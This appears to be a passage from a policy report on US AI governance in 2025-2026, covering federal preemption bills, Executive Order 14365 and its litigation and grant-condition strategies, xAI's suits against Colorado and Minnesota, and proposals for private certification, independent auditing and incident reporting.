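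The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes narrower preemption than the June draft's. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. General laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting minors would survive. So, probably, would California's training-data law, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The summary gives no expiry date for the preemption, while the summary of the June draft stated one prominently.

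This wording affects what California can do next. A state requirement for independent testing, which Newsom's administration proposed in November, would probably fall within the banned areas. An emergency shutdown power or a limit on using AI to design its successors might fall outside them, though a court could still find a conflict with federal law. The meaning of "new" is also unclear. If the clause covers only future laws, SB 53 could continue, but the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the clause's targets.

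The bill includes an emergency power that the June draft lacked. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and the developer could challenge the order in court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill in early September as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee sharing responsibility for it. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bipartisan Senate talks on a bill that would also have overridden state laws stalled before the end of September.

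| Proposal | State laws displaced | Duration | What states would keep | Federal duties on developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific regulation | 10 years | General laws, criminal laws, laws that help AI | None | House passed it; Senate removed it |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Similar, in states that took new BEAD money | 10 years | Everything, if they refused the money | None | Replaced by the compromise |
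| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Similar, with more exemptions | 5 years | Child-safety and likeness laws that did not burden AI unduly | None | Collapsed in a day; 99–1 vote followed |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Never settled in public | Never settled | Never settled | None agreed | Leaders dropped it |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that burden AI unduly, including on developer liability | Left to Congress | Laws that do not burden AI unduly | Few, with no new agency | Recommendations only |
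| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with the bill | As long as the federal provisions last | Laws that do not conflict | Duty of care, child safety | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models | 3 years | General laws and laws on deployment and use | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | Rewritten as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in the summary | General laws, laws on use, laws protecting minors | Similar, plus emergency orders | In committee in September |

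The 2025 House moratorium would have displaced almost every state AI law and imposed no federal duties. The later FRONTIER Act would displace only three kinds of state duty and impose more federal duties than any state does. Narrowing preemption was not enough to move the bill quickly, because members who object to preemption on principle will not accept even a narrow version, and an administration that dislikes strict duties has little reason to push for a bill that includes them.

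### What the Democratic majorities change

Any bill that the old Congress has not passed expires when the new one meets on January 3, 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. A preemption clause could still pass before then inside a larger measure such as the annual defense bill, but it would need votes from Senate Democrats, whose party is about to gain control of both chambers. Democrats have good reason to wait unless they get most of what they want.

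From January, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell, who helped remove the 2025 moratorium but wants a uniform standard, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. A moratorium alone has almost no chance in that Congress. A law that combines federal duties with preemption has a better chance, because Democrats will still need some Republican senators and Trump's signature, and preemption is the obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026, in Lawfare) predicts that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

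Democrats disagree about whether to make that trade. Trahan and two other House Democrats have already accepted some preemption, while Foushee rejects it entirely. Delay probably helps the opponents of preemption. If Congress does nothing, New York's act and then Illinois's audit requirements will take effect, and California may add stronger rules. Each new state law makes a federal deal more valuable to companies, which lets Democrats demand more in exchange. But waiting is risky for anyone worried about frontier models, since 47 states have no frontier safety law.

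Even Democrats who like the FRONTIER Act's duties may hesitate over who would administer them. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so if the bill became law in mid-2027, his Commerce Department would write the first rules, license the first auditors and hold the emergency power for about a year and a half. Democrats could ask for a Senate-confirmed official, stronger rights for state attorneys general, or a later start date for preemption so that no state law lapses before the federal rule replacing it takes effect.

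## Attempts to override state laws without Congress

When Republican leaders dropped preemption from the defense bill in December 2025, Trump turned to the powers he already had. A president can send the Justice Department to challenge a state law in court, tell agencies to use whatever rulemaking power Congress has given them, and try to make federal grants depend on a state's cooperation. He cannot repeal a state law or excuse anyone from obeying it. Lawsuits, rules and grant conditions all need a legal basis that a judge can examine, but the White House can call a state legislator without one.

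### What the order required

Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigned its five main measures to four parts of the government. The table shows how far each measure had progressed.

| Measure | Due | Progress by late 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; the department has backed xAI in two cases | The Constitution and existing federal law |
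| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Missed the deadline; states were still waiting in September | A statute on the department's telecommunications work |
| Ban on some BEAD money for listed states | March 11 | Postponed | The 2021 law that created BEAD |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11 | Proposed on July 1; still a proposal in late November | The FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
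| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in September | The Communications Act, if anything |

Trump also asked all agencies to consider withholding other discretionary grants from states with AI laws he opposed, but set no deadline. A state could keep its grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. More than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion in yearly federal grants to state and local governments is discretionary, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025).

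The order's exception for state child-safety laws applies only to the legislation the White House should propose to Congress, not to lawsuits or grants. Bullock thought officials might leave child-safety laws alone anyway, but warned that the category is so vague that a state could label almost any AI law a child-safety law.

### The task force and the missing list

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force one day before the deadline. Under her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the task force's members come from the department's senior offices and its Civil Division. The memo repeated the order's three grounds for a lawsuit: a state law might unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states, conflict with existing federal regulations, or be "otherwise unlawful".

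The task force had few grounds for challenging state laws, because there are few federal AI regulations for those laws to conflict with. A company facing high costs under a plainly preempted law could also sue on its own, and Bullock took the absence of such suits in 2025 as a sign that the cases against the obvious targets were weak.

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to guide the other agencies. It had to include state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs", and laws that violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The version Trump signed mentioned neither, which in Bullock's view made SB 53 a "merely probable" target rather than a virtually certain one.

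A list has no legal force of its own, so a listed state could keep enforcing its law until a court or Congress stopped it. But without a list, a legislature that wants to avoid trouble cannot tell which provisions to leave out, and a state that wants to sue has no decision to challenge. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that by April the department had missed its deadline by more than a month and did not answer questions about it.

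### The FTC's theory of truthful outputs

The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission would consider it unfair or deceptive for a company to steer a model's answers towards undisclosed goals, such as an ideology, when users expect something else. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law that seems to force companies to do this. It called such a law "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

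Suppose a bank asks a model which loan applicants are likely to repay, and the developer secretly changes some scores to even out approval rates between groups. The bank may well have been deceived, because the scores are not the forecast it thinks it has. If the developer explains the change in the contract, the bank knows what it is buying, so a state law that required the change and allowed the explanation would not require deception. Bullock makes this point against the FTC's theory, and adds that Colorado's 2024 act covered only discrimination that was already unlawful.

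Colorado's act was also an odd example for the commission to choose, because the state had replaced it seven weeks earlier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argued in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law at all. This claim is broader than it needs to be, since a federal rule that Congress authorised can displace a conflicting state law. A policy statement, unlike such a rule, only tells companies how the commission reads its statute, and a judge may find that reading persuasive or ignore it. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used its ban on deception to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

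### The FCC and telecommunications law

The FCC began looking for a way to preempt state AI laws before Trump signed the order. In September 2025 it asked for comments on whether such laws obstruct the building of communications networks. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, pointed to Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the commission act when a state or local rule prevents a company from offering telecommunications services. Carr described the section as a power over laws that block "modern infrastructure", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*.

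SB 53's incident-reporting requirements do not prevent anyone from building telecommunications networks. Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions made the same argument about a range of state laws, including ones on rents set by AI and consumer scams, writing that none was "remotely related" to limiting such networks, as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. After the order, Carr promised to open the proceeding it called for, but said the commission was "open-minded on where that goes" (FedScoop).

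A national disclosure standard would be useful if the FCC had the power to write one, but courts have become less willing to find such powers in old statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Under another recent doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, thought the FCC was very unlikely to succeed and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility" in a paper that Bullock quotes.

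### Broadband money

The threat to withhold BEAD funds had a better chance of changing state policy because it did not depend on overriding state laws. After cuts to construction costs, about $21 billion of the programme's $42.45 billion was likely to remain unspent. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold these leftover funds from states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". An equal split among the 56 states and territories would give each $375 million, although the real shares vary widely. By Cruz's account, the condition he had offered the Senate six months earlier would have put only $500 million of new money at risk.

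The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance on March 6, five days before it was due. The agency's head said it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

On September 3, NTIA announced that it would spend part of the leftover money on homes and businesses that still had no service. An outside estimate puts the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion. The agency will decide on other uses when it has a better idea of the cost. The new round could take 277 days, or until June 2027, if every step takes as long as the agency allows (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). The guidance on other uses will also have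 to specify which states cannot have the money because of their AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported on September 30 that states were still waiting.

### Limits on grant conditions

Congress may pay states to do things it could not order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that sold alcohol to people under 21. The Court said such conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. They also must not coerce the state. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had violated this last limit by threatening to take away all of a state's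 existing Medicaid funding, worth more than 10 percent of the average state's budget, if the state refused to expand the programme.

A ban on BEAD money for states with AI laws would probably not count as compulsion. A single payment of $375 million is far closer to the highway money in *Dole*, which was less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget, than to Medicaid funding. The ban would be less likely to meet the requirement that the condition relate to the purpose of the grant. The order argues that differing AI laws threaten BEAD-funded networks and the AI services that run on them. Bullock finds this "a hard argument to take seriously", since a duty to publish a safety framework has no obvious effect on a broadband installer. The condition's clarity is also a problem, because nobody mentioned AI laws when NTIA announced each state's allocation in June 2023.

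Congress has the power to set conditions on federal spending, and an agency may add only those that Congress has allowed. The BEAD statute does not mention state AI laws. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down Department of Transportation grant conditions that required states to help with immigration enforcement. The judge found that the conditions exceeded the department's authority, were arbitrary and violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending.

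States might still lose a BEAD case. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions under the programme from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states cannot bring the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. It also told courts to uphold those decisions unless they resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state would have to persuade a judge that its suit is about the limits of NTIA's power and so does not arise under the BEAD statute. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but Bullock calls it a narrow exception.

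California recently faced a similar condition outside AI. The terms of its $1.42 billion BEAD grant barred the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California took the money but disputed the terms, and said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and basic phone service. A state with good lawyers may try the same with an AI condition, though it risks having to repay the money.

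### The Dormant Commerce Clause

The order's most ambitious legal argument relies on the Dormant Commerce Clause and requires no act of Congress or agency rule. Courts have long inferred this rule from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted.

A court first asks whether a state law discriminates against outsiders. If New York made Californian AI developers pay for audits but exempted developers based in New York, a judge would almost certainly strike the law down. A law that treats everyone alike faces the easier test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), and survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

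In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that buyers would know the high-quality fruit came from Arizona. The grower already packed them in California, 31 miles away, and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant. The Court considered this far too great a burden to impose for the sake of Arizona's reputation. It noted that the case did not involve safety, where it gives states more leeway.

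Courts can also strike down a state law that directly conflicts with another state's. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver crossing between the two states would have had to stop and change them.

### What *Ross* changed

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made these challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and elsewhere had to rebuild barns or give up the Californian market. They estimated that complying would raise their costs by about 9 percent.

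The farmers conceded that the law did not discriminate, since it applied equally to Californian pigs, but argued that a state may not control how people do business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the idea that affecting business in other states is enough to make a law invalid. Their view greatly weakens the order's complaint that state AI laws "regulate beyond State borders", at least where the laws apply to products that companies offer in the state.

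The justices split on the *Pike* test. Three thought judges have no way to weigh money against the humane treatment of pigs. Four, including two of those three, thought the farmers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The remaining four would have let the case continue. Bullock reads the decision to mean that laws that do not discriminate are generally safe. That is a fair prediction but slightly too strong as a statement of the rule, because six justices accepted that *Pike* balancing still applies to such laws.

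### How SB 53 would fare

SB 53 does not discriminate against out-of-state companies, because it applies to frontier developers wherever they are based. Many of the largest are in California, so much of the burden falls on the state's own companies. New York has fewer of these developers, which makes the RAISE Act look more like a rule aimed at out-of-state companies. But the Supreme Court held in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) that burdening only out-of-state companies does not by itself make a law discriminatory.

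SB 53 also does not force developers to change their practices from state to state. A developer can satisfy both California and New York by reporting an incident within 72 hours. A challenger would therefore have to show under *Pike* that the act's burdens are excessive relative to its benefits. Andreessen Horowitz has argued that such laws are unlikely to deliver the large safety benefits claimed for them.

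The argument would require a judge to estimate how much the act reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, for a total of $50 million, and the act lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 million a year to the country, but a judge applying *Pike* would count local benefits, and about one American in nine lives in California. California's share would be roughly $11 million, well below the cost. If the act lowered the chance by a full percentage point, the share would be roughly $110 million, more than twice the cost. Nobody knows which of these reductions is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

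Most judges would leave that guess to the legislature. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". The cost is also small compared with the cost in *Ross*. For a developer with at least $500 million in revenue, $5 million is at most 1 percent of revenue. The challenge would be stronger if California used the act against a Texas laboratory that had no customers or staff in California and ran its model only in-house, because *Ross* dealt with goods sold within the state.

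A First Amendment challenge may be more dangerous to SB 53 than a Commerce Clause challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a state law requiring social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. The state could answer that a safety framework describes a company's own tests and precautions, which is closer to the facts on a product label than to an opinion about political speech. But SB 53 also requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a company could object that this makes it express a view on a disputed subject.

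### xAI's case against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over the 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30. The act required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI made four main claims:

- the act violated the First Amendment, because it would make the company change what its model Grok says and publish statements it disagreed with;
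- it violated the Dormant Commerce Clause by regulating AI development outside Colorado;
- its terms were too vague for a company to know how to comply;
- it denied people equal protection of the laws, because it exempted AI systems used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

The Justice Department intervened in the case later that month. Its own claim was about equal protection, so it did not test the order's theory about interstate commerce.

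The exemption was easier to challenge than the act as a whole, because it could have spared a company from liability under the act for using AI to favour applicants of some races, but not for favouring applicants of other races. Colorado could answer that the exemption did not require anyone to favour applicants by race, and that a company that did so would still have had to obey federal civil rights law. The First Amendment claim had the same weakness that Bullock had identified in the FTC's theory, because the act covered only differences in treatment or impact that were already unlawful.

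No judge decided the dispute over Colorado's 2024 act. xAI and the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement while the legislature reconsidered it. On May 14, before the act had taken effect, Governor Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of care and relies mainly on notices to the people an AI system affects. EPIC complained that the new law "removes 'many important safety and testing requirements'" in a statement reported by Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

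The lawsuit probably helped push Colorado to replace its AI act, but the act was already in trouble. Governor Polis had doubts when he signed it. The legislature had delayed it from February to June 2026, and a working group had proposed a replacement in March, before xAI sued. The suit gave legislators a reason to finish quickly, because if they kept the old act, the state would have to defend it against the federal government as well as a rich company.

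### xAI's case against Minnesota

Minnesota nonetheless passed a law in spring 2026 against "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. The law covers anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program that lets users do this. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that penalties run up to $500,000 per violation, and that xAI says in its complaint that a company can be liable even if it neither knew about the image nor intended it.

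xAI says that it already forbids users to make such images of real people without consent. Strict liability is therefore the part of the law that threatens it most. If ten users got past its filters, it could owe $5 million despite its policy. Minnesota could reply that a company which pays for each failure will build better filters, and that the person in the photograph suffers the same harm whatever the company intended.

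On July 27, the company sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on First Amendment grounds. It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad, meaning that it also covers a large amount of lawful speech. One example may be an adult asking a model to alter a picture of herself. Minnesota has a strong interest in protecting people from sexual images they never agreed to, but a court would have to consider whether a narrower law could protect them equally well.

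On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case. The department argued that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law. It was more cautious than in the Colorado case, perhaps because few politicians want to be seen defending nudification tools.

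Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31, the day before the law took effect, and a preliminary injunction on September 4. A company seeking an injunction before trial must normally show that it is likely to win and will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing. The company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that it did not expect immediate harm. He also found no irreparable harm, and found that the remaining considerations tipped "steeply" towards the state, according to AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

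Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The ruling therefore gives almost no indication of whether the law is constitutional, and another company that sued promptly over a similar law might get a different result. xAI appealed the same day, but Minnesota can enforce the law in the meantime unless a higher court intervenes.

### Calls to Republican states

The White House also pressured legislators directly. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that they included Republicans in Florida and Utah. The Axios report from April described the calls as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" that took the place of an actual federal policy.

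In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and the protection of children. In February the White House sent a Republican leader in the state senate a short memo calling the bill "unfixable", without saying which parts were wrong or offering a change that would have satisfied the administration. The memo had no legal force, and the order exempts child safety from the preemption the White House asked Congress for, but the bill never became law.

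Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, kept asking for a law to protect children and consumers from AI even after Trump signed the order. The state senate passed a bill, but leaders of the state house preferred to leave the subject to Washington and did not take it up. The White House's influence may have been decisive. However, DeSantis and the house leaders had been quarrelling over other matters for more than a year, and the house had its own reasons to deny him a victory.

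These calls would be hard to challenge in court. A president is allowed to tell a legislator of his own party that a bill is bad, and the legislator might listen because he agrees, fears a primary opponent, or needs federal money for his state. A lawsuit would need evidence of an unlawful threat, and legislators who gave in have little reason to provide it.

### Threats and rulings

By late November 2026, no court had accepted the FTC's theory or ruled on the task force's arguments. Federal pressure had affected state AI laws only by leading legislatures to amend them or not pass them. MultiState reports that Virginia's lawmakers also held back on AI bills in 2026 because of the threat to broadband money, although Democrats controlled the state and NTIA had not yet barred any state from receiving it.

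Legislators could reasonably delay an AI bill even if they think the funding threat is unlawful. For example, a state that expects $375 million and sees a 20 percent chance of losing it over the bill faces an expected loss of $75 million. If the state waits a year, it may learn which laws are on the Commerce list, and the sponsors can reintroduce the bill. Bullock predicted before the first deadline that the prospect of losing the money for years could discourage some legislators, even if their state would eventually win in court. If a state never passes its bill, it doesn't lose a grant over it, so no judge decides whether the condition was legal.

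The national figures show at most a modest effect from federal pressure. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 10 percent fewer than the 121 they had enacted by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed to that drop, but legislative calendars could account for up to four of the ten states, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Pluribus News concludes that Trump's campaign probably changed what kinds of bills passed but did little to reduce the number.

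The pressure was weakest in the states with frontier safety laws. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry had pointed out during the 2025 moratorium fight that small conservative states with many rural residents need BEAD funds, while California and New York can afford to go without them. New York, Illinois and California went ahead with frontier rules, or proposals for stronger ones, in the year after the order. Defying Trump also wins votes in those states, whereas a Republican who defies him in a state he carried easily may lose a primary.

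The administration's threats changed state law more than any ruling it obtained, but mainly in states that were unsure about regulating AI or had politicians who depended on Trump's goodwill. The threats may work less well in 2027, because each deadline that passes without a penalty makes the next threat easier to ignore, and because Democrats will control the new House. Trahan's November 19 summary of the FRONTIER Act describes a federal floor, which states could exceed, instead of a ceiling. A state that drops a bill to please the White House could find a year later that Congress would have let it keep the law.

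## Designs meant to limit capture and the abuse of regulatory power

Officials can make threats most effectively when the law lets them decide who gets a benefit, when, and why. Reformers have proposed several ways to limit that discretion, but most reduce one political risk while increasing another. Private certifiers, for example, would give officials less power over developers, but developers could then choose who judges them.

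### Why Ball rejects a central regulator

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made a detailed case for private certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that campaigns for this model. He worries that AI companies would capture a single agency, and that professions threatened by AI would lobby it for protection. Lawyers, for instance, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal work a model does. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

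He also doubts that an agency could do the job. Government is slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often underfunds even agencies that both parties support. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, for example, relies on outdated computer systems. Developers might also withhold sensitive information if they feared that another part of the government could use it against them.

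Ball also opposes leaving the problem to lawsuits. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI developers deserve similar protection when customers misuse their models. Otherwise, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first real standards as they decided cases about individual accidents.

The argument that professions will lobby a regulator to limit competition is strong against an agency that controls what models may do. It is much weaker against an office that only collects safety reports, because a profession would gain little from changing a reporting form.

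### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose to join one and undergo a yearly audit. While it was certified, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. OpenAI could probably still have been sued over the break-in at Hugging Face, since it was testing the models itself.

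Victims would bear much of the cost. If a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue only the criminal, who might be impossible to find. Ball suggests milder versions, such as limiting full protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

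The commission could revoke a certifier's licence but would have no general power to write rules. That would make political pressure harder to apply, since a developer could leave a certifier that officials had turned against it. But the president would appoint some of the commissioners, and a president who controlled the commission could threaten to revoke the licence of any certifier that accepted the developer.

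### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Developers might all choose the certifier with the weakest requirements. Ball would deter this through collective punishment. If a lax certifier's client causes serious harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and all its other clients lose their protection too. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

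Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer $20 million a year, including extra safeguards, and a lenient one costs $5 million. Losing legal protection would cost the developer $200 million. Choosing the lenient certifier saves $15 million a year, so the threat of revocation will deter the developer only if it thinks the commission is more than 7.5 percent likely to revoke its protection in a given year.

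Credit-rating agencies have operated in a similar market. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using recognised agencies' ratings in its rules, and other regulators increasingly relied on them. Many banks and pension funds had legal reasons to prefer highly rated bonds. The bonds' issuers chose and paid the agencies.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. More competition may have made the problem worse. In "How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?" (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, corporate ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose and became worse at predicting default. This counts against Ball's hope that competing certifiers would develop better methods.

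Under Ball's plan, developers would be exposed to lawsuits if their certifier lost its licence. The rating market had no similar penalty, since a bond issuer that picked a lenient agency normally kept the money it had raised. But regulators did not withdraw recognition from any of the three big agencies after 2008, because markets depended on them. If four of the five leading developers shared a lenient certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate too. AI certifiers would also get less feedback, since mortgage defaults exposed bad ratings within a few years, but a lax AI certifier could go a decade without a catastrophe.

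### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers could not shop for auditors if someone else chose and paid them. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a test of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

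The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than the chance that a model will help build a weapon. Still, it is the best evidence that auditors become more honest when their clients do not choose them. Anthropic suggested pooled funding for AI evaluators in June 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill on AI auditing. Such plans face opposition. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study.

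California enacted Senate Bill 813 in September 2026 without the main feature of Ball's plan. An early version would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final text, an audit that follows a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and nobody has to hire a verifier (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This preserves victims' rights but gives developers less reason to take part.

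The act lets the company under review pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a verifier still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, makes the related argument about the White House Accord that auditors who do the work properly need protection from competitors who don't. The author's firm would benefit from such rules.

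A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of auditors by January 2029 and then bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state AI law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that a Californian auditing system could add to the patchwork of state AI laws. Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot, Fathom reports. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether to license verifiers.

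SB 813 also lost a safeguard against political control. The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission. Encode, an AI safety group, asked that the legislature appoint some of the members so that no branch of government would have undue influence, and the bill's author agreed to let it appoint two. The final act drops the commission and gives its work to the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints.

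### Disclosure and incident reports

Bommasani and colleagues advised California to start by getting better information. They recommended that companies disclose more about their data, security, tests and effects on society, and that the law protect outside researchers who evaluate models. They also wanted a system for reporting harm after a model is released, and expected existing agencies to act on many of the reports without new powers over AI.

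Under a disclosure law, officials who can only receive reports have little to offer companies in exchange for favors. But a company can comply with the law and still release a dangerous model, and officials can still accept empty reports from a friendly company while questioning every line of a report from one that criticizes them.

A company that expects to be fined for a safety incident may decide that the event doesn't count as one. US aviation deals with this problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who impose penalties. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for AI would probably produce more honest reports, but a company could abuse the leniency by reporting its failures without fixing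 them.

### Approval before release

Disclosure cannot stop the release of a model that fails its tests. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that developers be required to submit frontier models to qualified outside testers, and that a regulator modelled on the FAA block or reverse the release of those that fail. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that such a system could be lawful but would need a new statute, because agencies cannot claim so much power under existing ones.

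Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it does cover the weights, they expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedures. They think secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show that publishing a paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

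They also advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that right begins. For example, a developer might have a right to a decision 30 days after it submits a complete application. The law would need to list what makes an application complete, or an official could delay the decision by repeatedly asking for more documents. Published criteria could define how much help with a weapon is too much without revealing the test questions, which a judge could examine in private.

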